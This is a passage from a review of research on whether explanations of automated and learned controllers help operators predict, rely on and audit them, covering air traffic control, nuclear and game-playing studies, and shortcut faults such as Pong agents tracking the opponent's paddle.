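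*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's summary in the European Commission's CORDIS database, describes a thought experiment in which the automation gives poor advice. Good explanations should then make controllers agree with it less. Average agreement therefore can't show whether explanations work unless the researchers know which advice controllers should have accepted. In these trials that was often a matter of taste, since 7 and 10 miles are both safe.

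Measuring understanding instead of agreement may give a different result. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning tested displays with ten participants and found that more transparency improved both how well they understood the agent's decisions and how well they thought they understood them. However, the traffic was a still picture, so participants could read the explanation without neglecting other aircraft.

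### What experienced controllers prefer

In the ARTIMATION project, the air traffic control experts preferred no explanation. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested the project's three screens on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students. The screens ranged from the solution alone to a storyboard with a timeline and alternatives. Each participant watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a screen for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they would use.

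In interviews afterwards, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the bare solution. Three students chose the heat map, with its red and green zones, and one chose the storyboard. The experts also rated the bare solution as more acceptable than either alternative, while the students' ratings did not differ significantly. Across both groups, people said they understood the bare solution better than the storyboard, which was meant to explain it.

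The experts preferred the bare solution mainly because they could decide sooner with it. They found it clear, whereas the coloured zones covered other information on the radar screen. They also tended to compare the advice with their own plan and assume that theirs was better, so a longer explanation of the advice was of little use to them. Some feared that studying the explanation would leave them "out of the loop" with the rest of their traffic.

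Familiarity may explain part of this preference, because the bare solution resembled tools that controllers already use, and they had little training with the other two. Brain recordings gave some conflicting evidence, as a measure that the researchers interpret as instinctive approval was higher among experts for the storyboard than for the bare solution. But that difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence compared with the same answer from all 11 people.

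A more serious limit is that the study's measure of performance was people's own opinion of whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate. The results therefore show what controllers would accept on their screens, which matters to anyone hoping to install such a system, but not whether they would work better with it.

In interviews by Fennedy and colleagues, controllers wanted explanations for more than writing reports. Seven of the eight wanted them when justifying a decision to a supervisor, and six wanted them in order to learn from the AI or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Two said that this kind of explanation mattered more after a shift than during one. Only half wanted to know the reasons for advice they disagreed with, and one said there was no need for an explanation after rejecting the advice.

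Five of the eight controllers saw no need for explanations when people doubt the system, which is when designers might expect the most demand for them. One thought that a distrustful person would be sceptical of the explanation too. The controllers most wanted explanations for writing reports and talking to supervisors, but they ranked these two tasks last in importance out of 11 goals. They ranked making sure the advice was safe first. With so few people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

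Several controllers suggested a compromise, such as a "Why?" button or explanations they could switch on and off. People in the ARTIMATION trials also asked for help on demand. Busy operators would then have less to read, but explanations on demand would fail in the situation the automation conundrum describes, because an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to ask for one.

### Why the reviews disagree

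Reviews of the research can give opposite impressions. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend in favour of transparency. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, more transparency appeared to improve situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites this review and two others as showing that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without increasing their workload or decision time. One of those two, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), drew on 81 studies.

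Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, came to a much less hopeful conclusion: there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". Rajabiyazdi found 46 suitable experiments, 30 of which measured how well people did the task. A meta-analysis has to put their results on a common scale, and this one used the standardised difference:

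d = (average score with transparency − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

*Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* took a weighted average of the results of ten comparable studies, using a method that allows the true effect to differ between settings. The average was too uncertain to conclude that transparency improves performance.

Transparency could still have an effect despite that finding. If the average were 0.3 and the plausible range ran from −0.1 to 0.7, the best guess would be a modest benefit, though we couldn't rule out a small harm. A narrative review of the same ten studies could accurately report that four found an improvement, five found no clear difference and one found a decline, and describe this as a promising trend.

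The reviews also covered different outcomes. Van de Merwe and colleagues considered awareness and workload alongside performance, while Rajabiyazdi's finished analysis covered only performance. The choice of outcome matters a lot for the ship experiment, which would count as a success for awareness, neutral for workload and a failure for speed.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice and 75 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 70 of the right ones but rejects only 12 of the wrong ones, making 82 correct decisions. The operator is more accurate but also accepts three more pieces of bad advice. If following that advice causes collisions, the explanations have made the system more dangerous.

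Something like this has happened in laboratory experiments in which people chose unmanned vehicles for military missions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier studies in which transparency biased people towards agreeing with the automation's advice. They got better overall at telling good advice from bad, but mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. In another experiment, participants rejected less of the bad advice than before.

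The choice of studies probably matters just as much. Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,575 papers, kept only peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical fields, and compared any lower degree of transparency with any higher one. Just over half of the 17 studies were military, and only one was nuclear. Rajabiyazdi required like-for-like comparisons, such as a display with one more type of information against the same display without it. If people benefit only when they see the reasons and the predictions together, a comparison that adds only one of them won't show the benefit.

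Neither review settles whether transparency helps professionals. Only one of Rajabiyazdi's ten studies involved highly skilled people. Rajabiyazdi also had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and leave out failures, which would make the true average lower than the measured one. Bhaskara's review for the Australian defence department is one of those usually cited in favour of transparency, but Bhaskara noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

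An average across the studies may not be useful anyway. It would combine the nuclear experiments on small devices, where transparency helped, with the one on procedures, where it did not, and would describe neither. A designer would do better to rely on the study that most resembles the planned control room, even if that study is small.

### Written rules and learned ones

Most of this evidence is not about learned controllers. The table shows where each system's decisions came from and what the fuller displays added.

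| System | Source of its decisions | What fuller displays added |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, small devices | Rules written by engineers | The devices' activity and limits |
| Nuclear plant, automated procedures | Written procedures | The agent's activity |
| ARTIMATION | A search through possible routes | Good and bad alternatives |
| MAHALO, personal advice | Patterns the researchers found in one controller's solutions | A diagram and the intended separation |
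| MAHALO, group advice | A network trained on controllers' solutions | The same |
| MAHALO, optimal advice | A written formula with learned settings | The same |

ARTIMATION used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible sets of routes, keeps mostly the best, combines and alters them, and repeats this until it finds a good solution. It runs a new search for each conflict, without using a learned policy. Even in MAHALO, the researchers had too little data to train a network for each controller, so they wrote the personal models themselves.

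When an interlock blocks a pump, the display can show the exact condition that the software checks. If operators do no better with such a display, the cause must be the design, the task or the people, because the explanation is correct. If operators do no better with an explanation of a learned controller, another possible cause is that the explanation is false.

MAHALO contains examples of both. Its optimal adviser used a formula that treats aircraft like electric charges that repel each other and are attracted to their destinations. Q-learning adjusted the formula's settings, including the target separation. So when the text gave that separation, the number was one the system had used.

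The network behind the group advice instead received an image of the diagram and picked a turn that resembled those controllers had made. It seems to have had no target separation, in which case the distance in the text described the result of the turn, not the reason for it. The diagram showed controllers the network's input, but not which part of it had led to the turn. The trial compared how people responded to the displays and was not designed to check whether the explanations were faithful.

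Rajabiyazdi tested explanations closer to those used for learned systems. A learned model predicted when hydraulic parts would need replacing, and displays showed its decision rules, the weight it gave each reading, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations helped, but the participants were 24 chemical engineering students.

Skraaning and colleagues expect nuclear plants to use learning systems eventually. They suggest that operators should then aim for "attainable comprehension", a simplified rationale for decisions that nobody can follow in full. The nuclear experiments give little support for this, because the operators who benefited from transparency were looking at simple devices they could understand completely.

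## Do explanations help people predict and work with a learned agent?

Laboratory experiments use learned agents more often than the trials with professionals did, but the participants are mainly students and online volunteers, and the tasks are games and simulated drives. When researchers report that an explanation "helped", they may mean any of four things:

- *Prediction.* People can say what the agent will do next.
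- *Performance.* People and the agent do the job better together.
- *Reliance.* People follow the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
- *Liking.* People find the explanation clear or satisfying, or say that they trust the agent more.

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or worse. A technician who has read the cooling tree can predict all its actions, but the plant will run no better if those actions are already good. If the technician likes an explanation so much that they stop checking the controller, they rely on it less appropriately than before.

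### Predicting what the agent will do

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched a learned agent play a simple war game in which it repeatedly had to attack something in one of four quarters of the map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed.

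At each of 14 decisions, people guessed what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the different kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions of the agent than the group with none (p = 0.005). Neither explanation was enough by itself. But no group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions. When the agent made a choice that most people found odd, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing.

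At three other decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

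Some of the improvement in the descriptions may just reflect vocabulary. People earned credit for writing that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 who did so had seen the reward bars, which display expected scores. But eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed the subtler fact that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. It expected these penalties because it had sometimes attacked at random during training.

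Alabdulkarim and colleagues had more success with prediction. Their explanations name the source of reward or danger behind a choice, such as a flight of stairs. In the first of two experiments, 81 people watched an agent cross a grid to a green square and predicted which way it would go. Some of the coloured shapes carried a penalty, but nobody told the participants which. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone's prediction was wrong, gave each group its explanation, and counted correct predictions in the next two rounds.

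| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Sources of reward and danger, in words | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average value of each route, as a number | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that these explanations are better than no explanation, but not that they are better than numbers or heat maps.

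The second experiment used a more complicated game, similar to Minecraft, with the pictures changed so that experienced players had no advantage. It had 96 participants in three groups of 32. In the group that got an explanation in words, the number who predicted correctly rose from 13 to 23. It stayed at 9 in the group that saw the agent's values as numbers, and went from 12 to 11 in the group that got no explanation.

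That is a large improvement, but the test was easy. The explanation of the agent's first decision listed the factors that would most influence the agent from then on, and the correct answer to the next question was the strongest of these, so people may only have had to remember what they had just read. The grid experiment was harder because people had to apply what they had learned about the dangerous shapes to a new round.

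The predictors behind these explanations are separate from the agent, and the action they jointly chose matched the agent's 72 per cent of the time across the grid. Agreement rose above 90 per cent where a reward had a strong influence, which is where people are most likely to want an explanation.

Singh and colleagues tested whether people could work out why an agent had failed, a task close to prediction. All 70 participants watched videos of the coffee-making agents in kitchens where someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and 37 of them also saw generated pictures of the kitchen the agent expected. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one-in-sixteen chance of being right.

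People with the pictures were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without. Both groups took about as long over each case, but those with the pictures reported less mental effort. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27 per cent of people with the pictures identified and 3 per cent of those without. This is good evidence that the pictures help with diagnosis, at least for agents deliberately trained to be brittle. People with the pictures also reported more trust in the system, although they had just watched it fail four times. This makes sense if they meant that they trusted its error reports, but if they meant that they trusted it to make coffee, the explanations had misled them.

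### The same rule as a tree, a text or a program

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) kept the content of an explanation fixed and changed only its format. They asked 231 people to predict the moves of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a decision tree of depth three, which each person saw as a tree diagram, a paragraph, simpler text with indented lines, or a short program.

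Everyone predicted the car's next moves in four clips, then received the rule and predicted the same clips again. They also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers converted to a number from 0.2 to 1:

score = sum of (± confidence after) − sum of (± confidence before)

The sign is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 before seeing the rule and right with a confidence of 0.8 afterwards gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that clip. The maximum gain over the four clips is 8 points.

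People with the tree diagram gained about 2.5 points more than people with the simplified text and got more answers right. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful. A company that chose its explanations by how useful customers rated them would have picked one that was worse for predicting the car.

The less computer science experience people had, the better the simplified text did relative to the tree. The size of this effect is uncertain because only 46 of the 231 people reported any such experience, but a diagram of nested tests is unlikely to suit everyone equally well.

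The researchers also varied people's first impression of the car. In a one-minute opening video, half the participants saw it crash and half saw it reach a finish line, though the same rule drove the car in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the system afterwards, but they understood the rule just as well. A real accident might affect people more than a simulated one.

### Building a house with a readable robot

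An agent that people can predict should be easier to work with. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested this in Minecraft. A person and a robot had to build a house from 89 parts. The robot could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could put the house together.

Two decision trees controlled the robot, each two levels deep with four leaves. The first inferred what the person was doing, and the second used that to choose the robot's next job. The researchers wrote these readable trees by hand, rather than having the robot learn them, and adjusted them in a pilot study until the robot cooperated well.

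In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase stating the robot's current decision, and the trees with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered questions. Neither kind of explanation helped them say what was happening in the game. Both helped them understand how the robot made decisions, and the trees helped more. Only the trees significantly improved their answers about what the robot would do next.

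In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot three times, once under each condition. They thought they were working with three different robots. The researchers divided them into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" by how fast each had built the house alone, though even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Novices finished faster with the short phrases than with no explanation, but the trees did not help them. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower with both trees on the screen than with only the one that chose the robot's jobs. The display that had been best for prediction helped neither group to build. Yet both groups rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation.

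Paleja and colleagues think the cause is attention. People stop placing blocks while they read a decision tree, so an explanation helps only if it saves more time than it takes to read. A short phrase did save novices more time than it took. Experts had less to gain, because the robot was cooperative and probably did what they expected.

This account is plausible, and the experts' trouble with the second tree supports it, but the researchers did not report measuring where people looked. The paper's supplement, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming Supplmentary*, reports no significant difference between the three conditions on a questionnaire about mental workload. The researchers also split the group only after noticing that the solo building times fell into two clusters, and the experts' loss was only just significant (p ≈ 0.04). Both findings need repeating with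 more people.

### Reading the partner's rule, or changing it

If the trees failed because people had to read them while building, showing them between games should help. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with the soup-making game Overcooked.

The researchers first showed how much it can matter to understand a partner. When a person playing with one publicly available agent tried to pass ingredients across a counter, an efficient way to play, the agent froze for about 80 per cent of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. When the person instead worked separately, which suited the agent, the team scored 40. The researchers had discovered that this suited the agent by playing with it repeatedly, without an explanation.

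For the main experiment they trained decision trees by reinforcement learning and cut out the redundant branches, which left trees with only two or three leaves. Fifty people, ten in each group, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. The groups differed in their partner and in what happened between rounds:

- The first group could see and edit the partner's tree.
- The second saw a new tree after the partner had spent five minutes retraining on their play.
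- The third saw a tree that never changed.
- The fourth played with the same tree as the third but never saw it.
- The fifth played with a neural network that had trained with many different partners.

Only the explanation differed between the third and fourth groups, so comparing them is an unusually clean test. Seeing the tree made no significant difference to their scores. The tree was not on the screen during play, so it can't have distracted them. Perhaps people could work out such a small tree just by playing with it. Understanding this partner may also have been of little use because it was not very good. In simulations of the more complex kitchen, the tree scored 171 and the neural network 295.

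In that kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved from round to round. They did not clearly catch up with the group that played with the neural network, though the difference between the two groups was not significant. In the simpler kitchen, where the players had to pass items to each other, editing had no clear benefit and the neural network was the best partner.

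This suggests that an explanation is more useful to people who can act on it. Learning that the cooling controller adds the second chiller too early does little for a technician unless someone can change the threshold. But editing a tree takes some skill. People who already knew about decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editing screen ranged from good to poor. In the more complex kitchen, all five groups also stayed well below the 408 points that two simple handwritten programs scored by sharing ingredients.

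Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, gave people explanations while they played the game, again with a learned partner. One part of the agent chose from 12 named jobs, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carried out the job. The explanation stated the chosen job, so it was accurate about what the agent was trying to do, but it gave no reason for the choice.

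In early trials, a constant stream of these statements overwhelmed people. The final version gave explanations only at useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and at least six seconds apart. Of the 38 participants, 14 received no explanations, 14 read them on the screen and 10 heard them.

People with explanations scored 114 on average and people without them scored 125, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Based on the reported figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. Explanations are therefore unlikely to help much in this game, and they could still do moderate harm.

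Those who heard the explanations improved by 11 points a session, compared with 5 for those who had none. This difference could also easily be due to chance. Several people in the text group said they had not noticed the explanations until the later sessions, so their scores are weak evidence of how reading explanations affects performance. The agent also sometimes changed plans halfway through a job, so its actions no longer matched what it had announced.

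### Wrong advice and wrong explanations

None of these experiments measured whether people overruled an agent when it was wrong. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, but without a learned controller. They gave 286 people multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, along with a virtual assistant's suggested answers. In the main part of the test, 5 of the 14 suggestions were wrong.

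Each person received one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. The kinds included decision trees, similar past cases, the importance of each fact, and a description of what would have led to a different answer. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and the explanation of a wrong answer always supported that answer.

People's ratings of the explanations differed clearly, with descriptions of what would have changed the answer rated highest and a list of probabilities lowest. But the kind of explanation had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, how long they took, how much they trusted the assistant, or how often they accepted its right or wrong suggestions. People who gave higher ratings did answer slightly more accurately, but ratings accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of 0.15).

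The experiment gives strong reason not to treat ratings as evidence that people will make better decisions. It is a less fair test of whether explanations expose mistakes, because an explanation written to support a wrong answer is meant to sound reasonable. A faithful explanation of a real controller's mistake might contain something absurd, such as a server room at −40 °C.

Explanations can also be wrong when the agent acts correctly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a self-driving car that always drove correctly. Each person saw nine situations, with three versions of each. In the first version, the car gave an accurate explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second, it gave the wrong reason, calling the pedestrian a cyclist. In the third, it also misdescribed its own action, such as announcing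 a merge to the right while it was slowing down.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The result in the third row surprised the researchers because the driving was identical. People's confidence in the driving fell further when the announced action would have caused an accident if the car had carried it out.

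Whether people were right to rate the driving lower depends on where the explanation comes from. If the software that steers the car also produces the explanation, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake at the next crossing. If a separate program writes the explanation afterwards, its errors are little evidence of how well the car drives. Passengers can't tell which kind of system they are riding in, so a faulty explanation from a separate program could make them give up a good controller.

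The participants were not in a moving car and only stated what they would prefer to do. They saw each situation three times, which made the errors hard to miss, and they could check each explanation by looking at the road. A technician at the cooling plant could not see as easily that an explanation about overheating was false. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system.

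### How far the experiments reach

The samples are often too small to support a finding of "no effect". With ten people in each group, as in the Overcooked experiment with editable trees, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large. Fernandes and Sardinha observed a difference of about half a standard deviation. They would have needed roughly 60 people in each group for the same chance of detecting a difference of that size.

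Most participants also had very little time with the agent. The driving and grid studies took between 10 and 20 minutes, and even the Minecraft sessions lasted less than two hours. A tree that slows someone down on the first day may take almost no effort to read after a month, when the person may know it by heart. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest experiments over several days for this reason.

A more serious problem for anyone interested in learned controllers is that people wrote the policy trees by hand in both the Minecraft and the highway experiments, presumably using rules that seemed sensible to them. A learned policy may do things that no person would think of, as the agent in the war game did. Explanations could help most in these cases, because people who rely on common sense will predict wrongly, but the explanations that Anderson and colleagues tested failed in such cases.

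Reliance is the largest gap. Measuring it requires counting how often people override a learned controller's good actions as well as its bad ones, because explanations may lead them to override more of both. Suppose that without explanations, technicians override 30 per cent of the cooling controller's bad actions and 10 per cent of its good ones. With explanations, they override 50 per cent of the bad ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. They stop more mistakes, but the difference between the two rates is still 20 points. The explanations have made them more suspicious of everything the controller does, without making them much better at telling which actions are wrong.

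## Can people find faults in learned behaviour by inspecting it?

Explanations are most likely to expose faults for auditors, who have more time than operators and can examine the whole policy. In the clearest success, researchers read a policy for playing Pong and found a mistake that high scores and plausible heat maps had hidden.

### Watching the wrong paddle

In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained neural networks to play it from the screen image. The networks averaged 20.9 points out of a possible 21 on an older version of the game. On a newer version, which sometimes repeats the player's last move at random, they averaged 16.4, still above the human reference score of 14.6. (The research group's own summary, TU Darmstadt's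 *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, calls the score perfect, which is nearly true of the older version.)

The networks relied on the opponent's paddle to position their own, but the heat maps were reassuring too. They were bright around the ball and both paddles, as you would expect if the networks were aiming the ball past the opponent.

This works because the computer opponent follows the height of the ball with a slight delay. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. A policy that relies on the paddle's position therefore scores about as well as one that relies on the ball's, and nobody could tell the two apart from ordinary games, however many were played. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a rule like this, which works in training for the wrong reason and fails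 when conditions change.

To separate the two, the researchers changed the game without retraining the agents. In one version, the opponent was invisible but still played. The agents could no longer return the ball and did about as badly as random play, which loses nearly every point. In another version, the opponent stopped moving once it had hit the ball. This test is fairer because both paddles stay visible, whereas a network might fail with an invisible opponent because it has never seen a picture with only one paddle.

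Blüml, Tatai and colleagues later gave the second test to networks trained by six different methods (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025). Scores range from −21 (losing every point) to 21 (winning every point).

| Training method | Normal opponent | Opponent that stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
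| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six collapsed, even though an opponent that stands still should be easier to beat. The exception, IMPALA, used a more complex network and was a weaker player to begin with. So training in Pong usually produces the shortcut.

### How a readable agent exposed it

The researchers found the shortcut in a different kind of agent, one built around *concept bottlenecks*, which make it describe a situation in named concepts before it chooses an action. The agents made by Delfosse and colleagues do this in three steps:

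1. *Objects.* Software lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. *Relations.* Fixed formulas turn these into quantities like the speed of an object or the distance between two of them.
3. *Action.* A decision tree chooses the action from the objects and relations.

The last step starts as a small neural network, which is easier to train, and VIPER then copies it into a tree. A cooling controller could work the same way. It might list the server rooms with their temperatures, calculate how far each is below its limit and how fast it is warming, and use those figures to choose a setting.

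These agents played about as well as ordinary networks, or better, in most of the nine games tested. The Pong agent scored 17.2 on average. When the researchers followed the branch it used in one position, they found that its decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that it largely ignored the ball. They looked closely at the opponent only after this, and noticed how faithfully it follows the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

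Reading the tree made the researchers suspect that the ordinary networks had the same fault, and they confirmed this with the altered games. The tree alone did not prove it, since nobody can read those networks. Anyone could have found the shortcut by hiding the opponent, but nobody seems to have thought of doing so until reading the tree gave them the idea.

The researchers fixed this fault simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against an invisible opponent. It cannot aim at the gap its opponent has left, so it wins with steep shots that are hard for any opponent to reach. A small reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped agents from relying on the opponent.

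Other faults came from the reward rather than from a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. Once the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the agent completed the level.

Their first correction in Skiing created a new fault. They rewarded the agent for being close to the two flags of the next gate, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again. Corrections like this also need to be checked.

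Concept bottlenecks also depend on a good list of concepts. These agents read object positions from the game's memory, where they are nearly perfect. In a separate test, most agents also learned well from positions with simulated errors. The objects and distances don't describe the maze in Ms Pac-Man, so an agent would need other concepts to navigate it. A plant's sensors already have names, which makes the first step easier. But if engineers leave out a quantity that matters, the policy may be poor even though no single branch looks wrong.

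### Shortcuts in other games

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in 17 games by changing colours, removing enemies or stopping traffic. They meant most of the changes to make the game easier, or at least no harder. To check, they had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and an altered version. People did better on 13 of the altered games, slightly worse on one, and clearly worse only on Ms Pac-Man with a new maze.

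The networks' scores mostly fell. IMPALA, which had still played well after the change to Pong, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others did even worse. The table gives average scores for two training methods.

| Game | Change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a busy road) | All the cars stand still | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
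| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

The researchers attribute these losses to shortcuts, but the causes probably differ. In Kangaroo, the agents had been earning points from monkeys that were no longer there, and the score of zero shows that they had never learned to reach the joey. In Boxing, the network had only ever controlled a boxer of one colour, so nothing in its training taught it to treat a red one as the same boxer. People can do this because of what they know from outside the game. The network lacks that general knowledge, which is a different problem from choosing the right action for the wrong reason.

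When a policy fails in an altered game, we learn that it depends on whatever changed, but not how. For example, two networks might fail in Freeway when the cars stop, one because it times its steps by a particular car, and the other because it has never seen a stationary car and does nothing. An engineer would fix these faults in different ways.

Readable agents can learn shortcuts as well. The tree-based agents lost less than 30 per cent of their score on 9 of the 15 games. Changes of colour barely affected agents that received lists of objects, but changes to how the game works often greatly reduced their performance. Making a policy readable helps only if somebody reads it and recognises its faults.

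Researchers now use altered games to test new designs. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on 13 games, then tested on modified versions. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) includes modified versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest, a submarine game.

### Impossible predictions

Some controllers predict the results of many possible actions before choosing one. An auditor can inspect these predictions, and may recognise one as impossible even if they could not pick a better action.

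Lam, Lin and colleagues tried this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), using an agent that plays Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft II. Each of the two players defends two bases, one in an upper lane and one in a lower lane. Each round, the players buy buildings that produce troops, which march down the lane and attack. The agent was probably better than most people with some experience of the game.

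At each decision the agent considers 20 actions of its own against 10 by its opponent, then looks one round further with 5 of its own against 3. That makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 predicted positions, or 120,000 over a full game of 40 decisions. The agent used these predictions to choose its actions, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but there are too many for anyone to read them all.

Five people who had developed the agent or its software spent about four hours searching. They started with 13 games that the agent had lost, and looked at moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. They found several kinds of mistake:

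- A damaged base regained health, which the rules do not allow.
- The opponent had troops but no building that could have produced them.
- Two predictions gave different numbers of troops in a lane where neither player had done anything.
- The agent went on planning after its base had no health left, when the game would already be over.

Each mistake breaks a rule that can be stated in one sentence, so a program can search for more mistakes of the same kind. The team wrote one to search six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of the games, the agent had predicted this at the decision just before it lost. Like formal verification, such a program checks only what somebody thought to specify, so people are useful for noticing each kind of mistake the first time.

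The study is encouraging, but it had no comparison group, and the people searching for faults knew the agent better than an outside auditor would. It also doesn't report whether these mistakes caused the defeats, or whether the agent played better without them. A larger worry is that the search started from lost games. An audit before use has to find faults that haven't yet caused any harm, so it would have no defeats to start from.

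### A procedure for reviewing decisions

The same research group then tested people who had not built the agent. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked whether a set procedure would help them find its mistakes. After-Action Review for AI is adapted from a debriefing method that the US Army devised for assessing people's decisions in training. It has seven steps:

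1. The facilitator explains the rules of the game or task.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The assessor identifies what did happen.
5. The assessor suggests why.
6. The assessor writes down what this decision has taught them.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws general lessons from all of them.

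The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They watched a recorded game of Tug of War and examined part of the agent's predictions at two decisions. Those predictions contained ten known mistakes. The agent had made mistakes of all these kinds, but the researchers exaggerated those too small to notice.

Participants were assigned by coin toss, 33 to the review group and 32 to the other. The review group had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They also had to finish one line of predictions before starting the next, and could label the problems they found. The other group said only what the agent had done and then searched in any order.

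| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

*Recall* is the share of the ten mistakes that a person found, with partial credit for an incomplete description. *Precision* is the share of a person's reports that matched one of the ten. Someone who reports more problems usually finds more real ones but also raises more false alarms, so it is a good sign that both recall and precision rose. The evidence for the rise in precision (p = 0.046) is much weaker than for the rise in recall (p < 0.0001).

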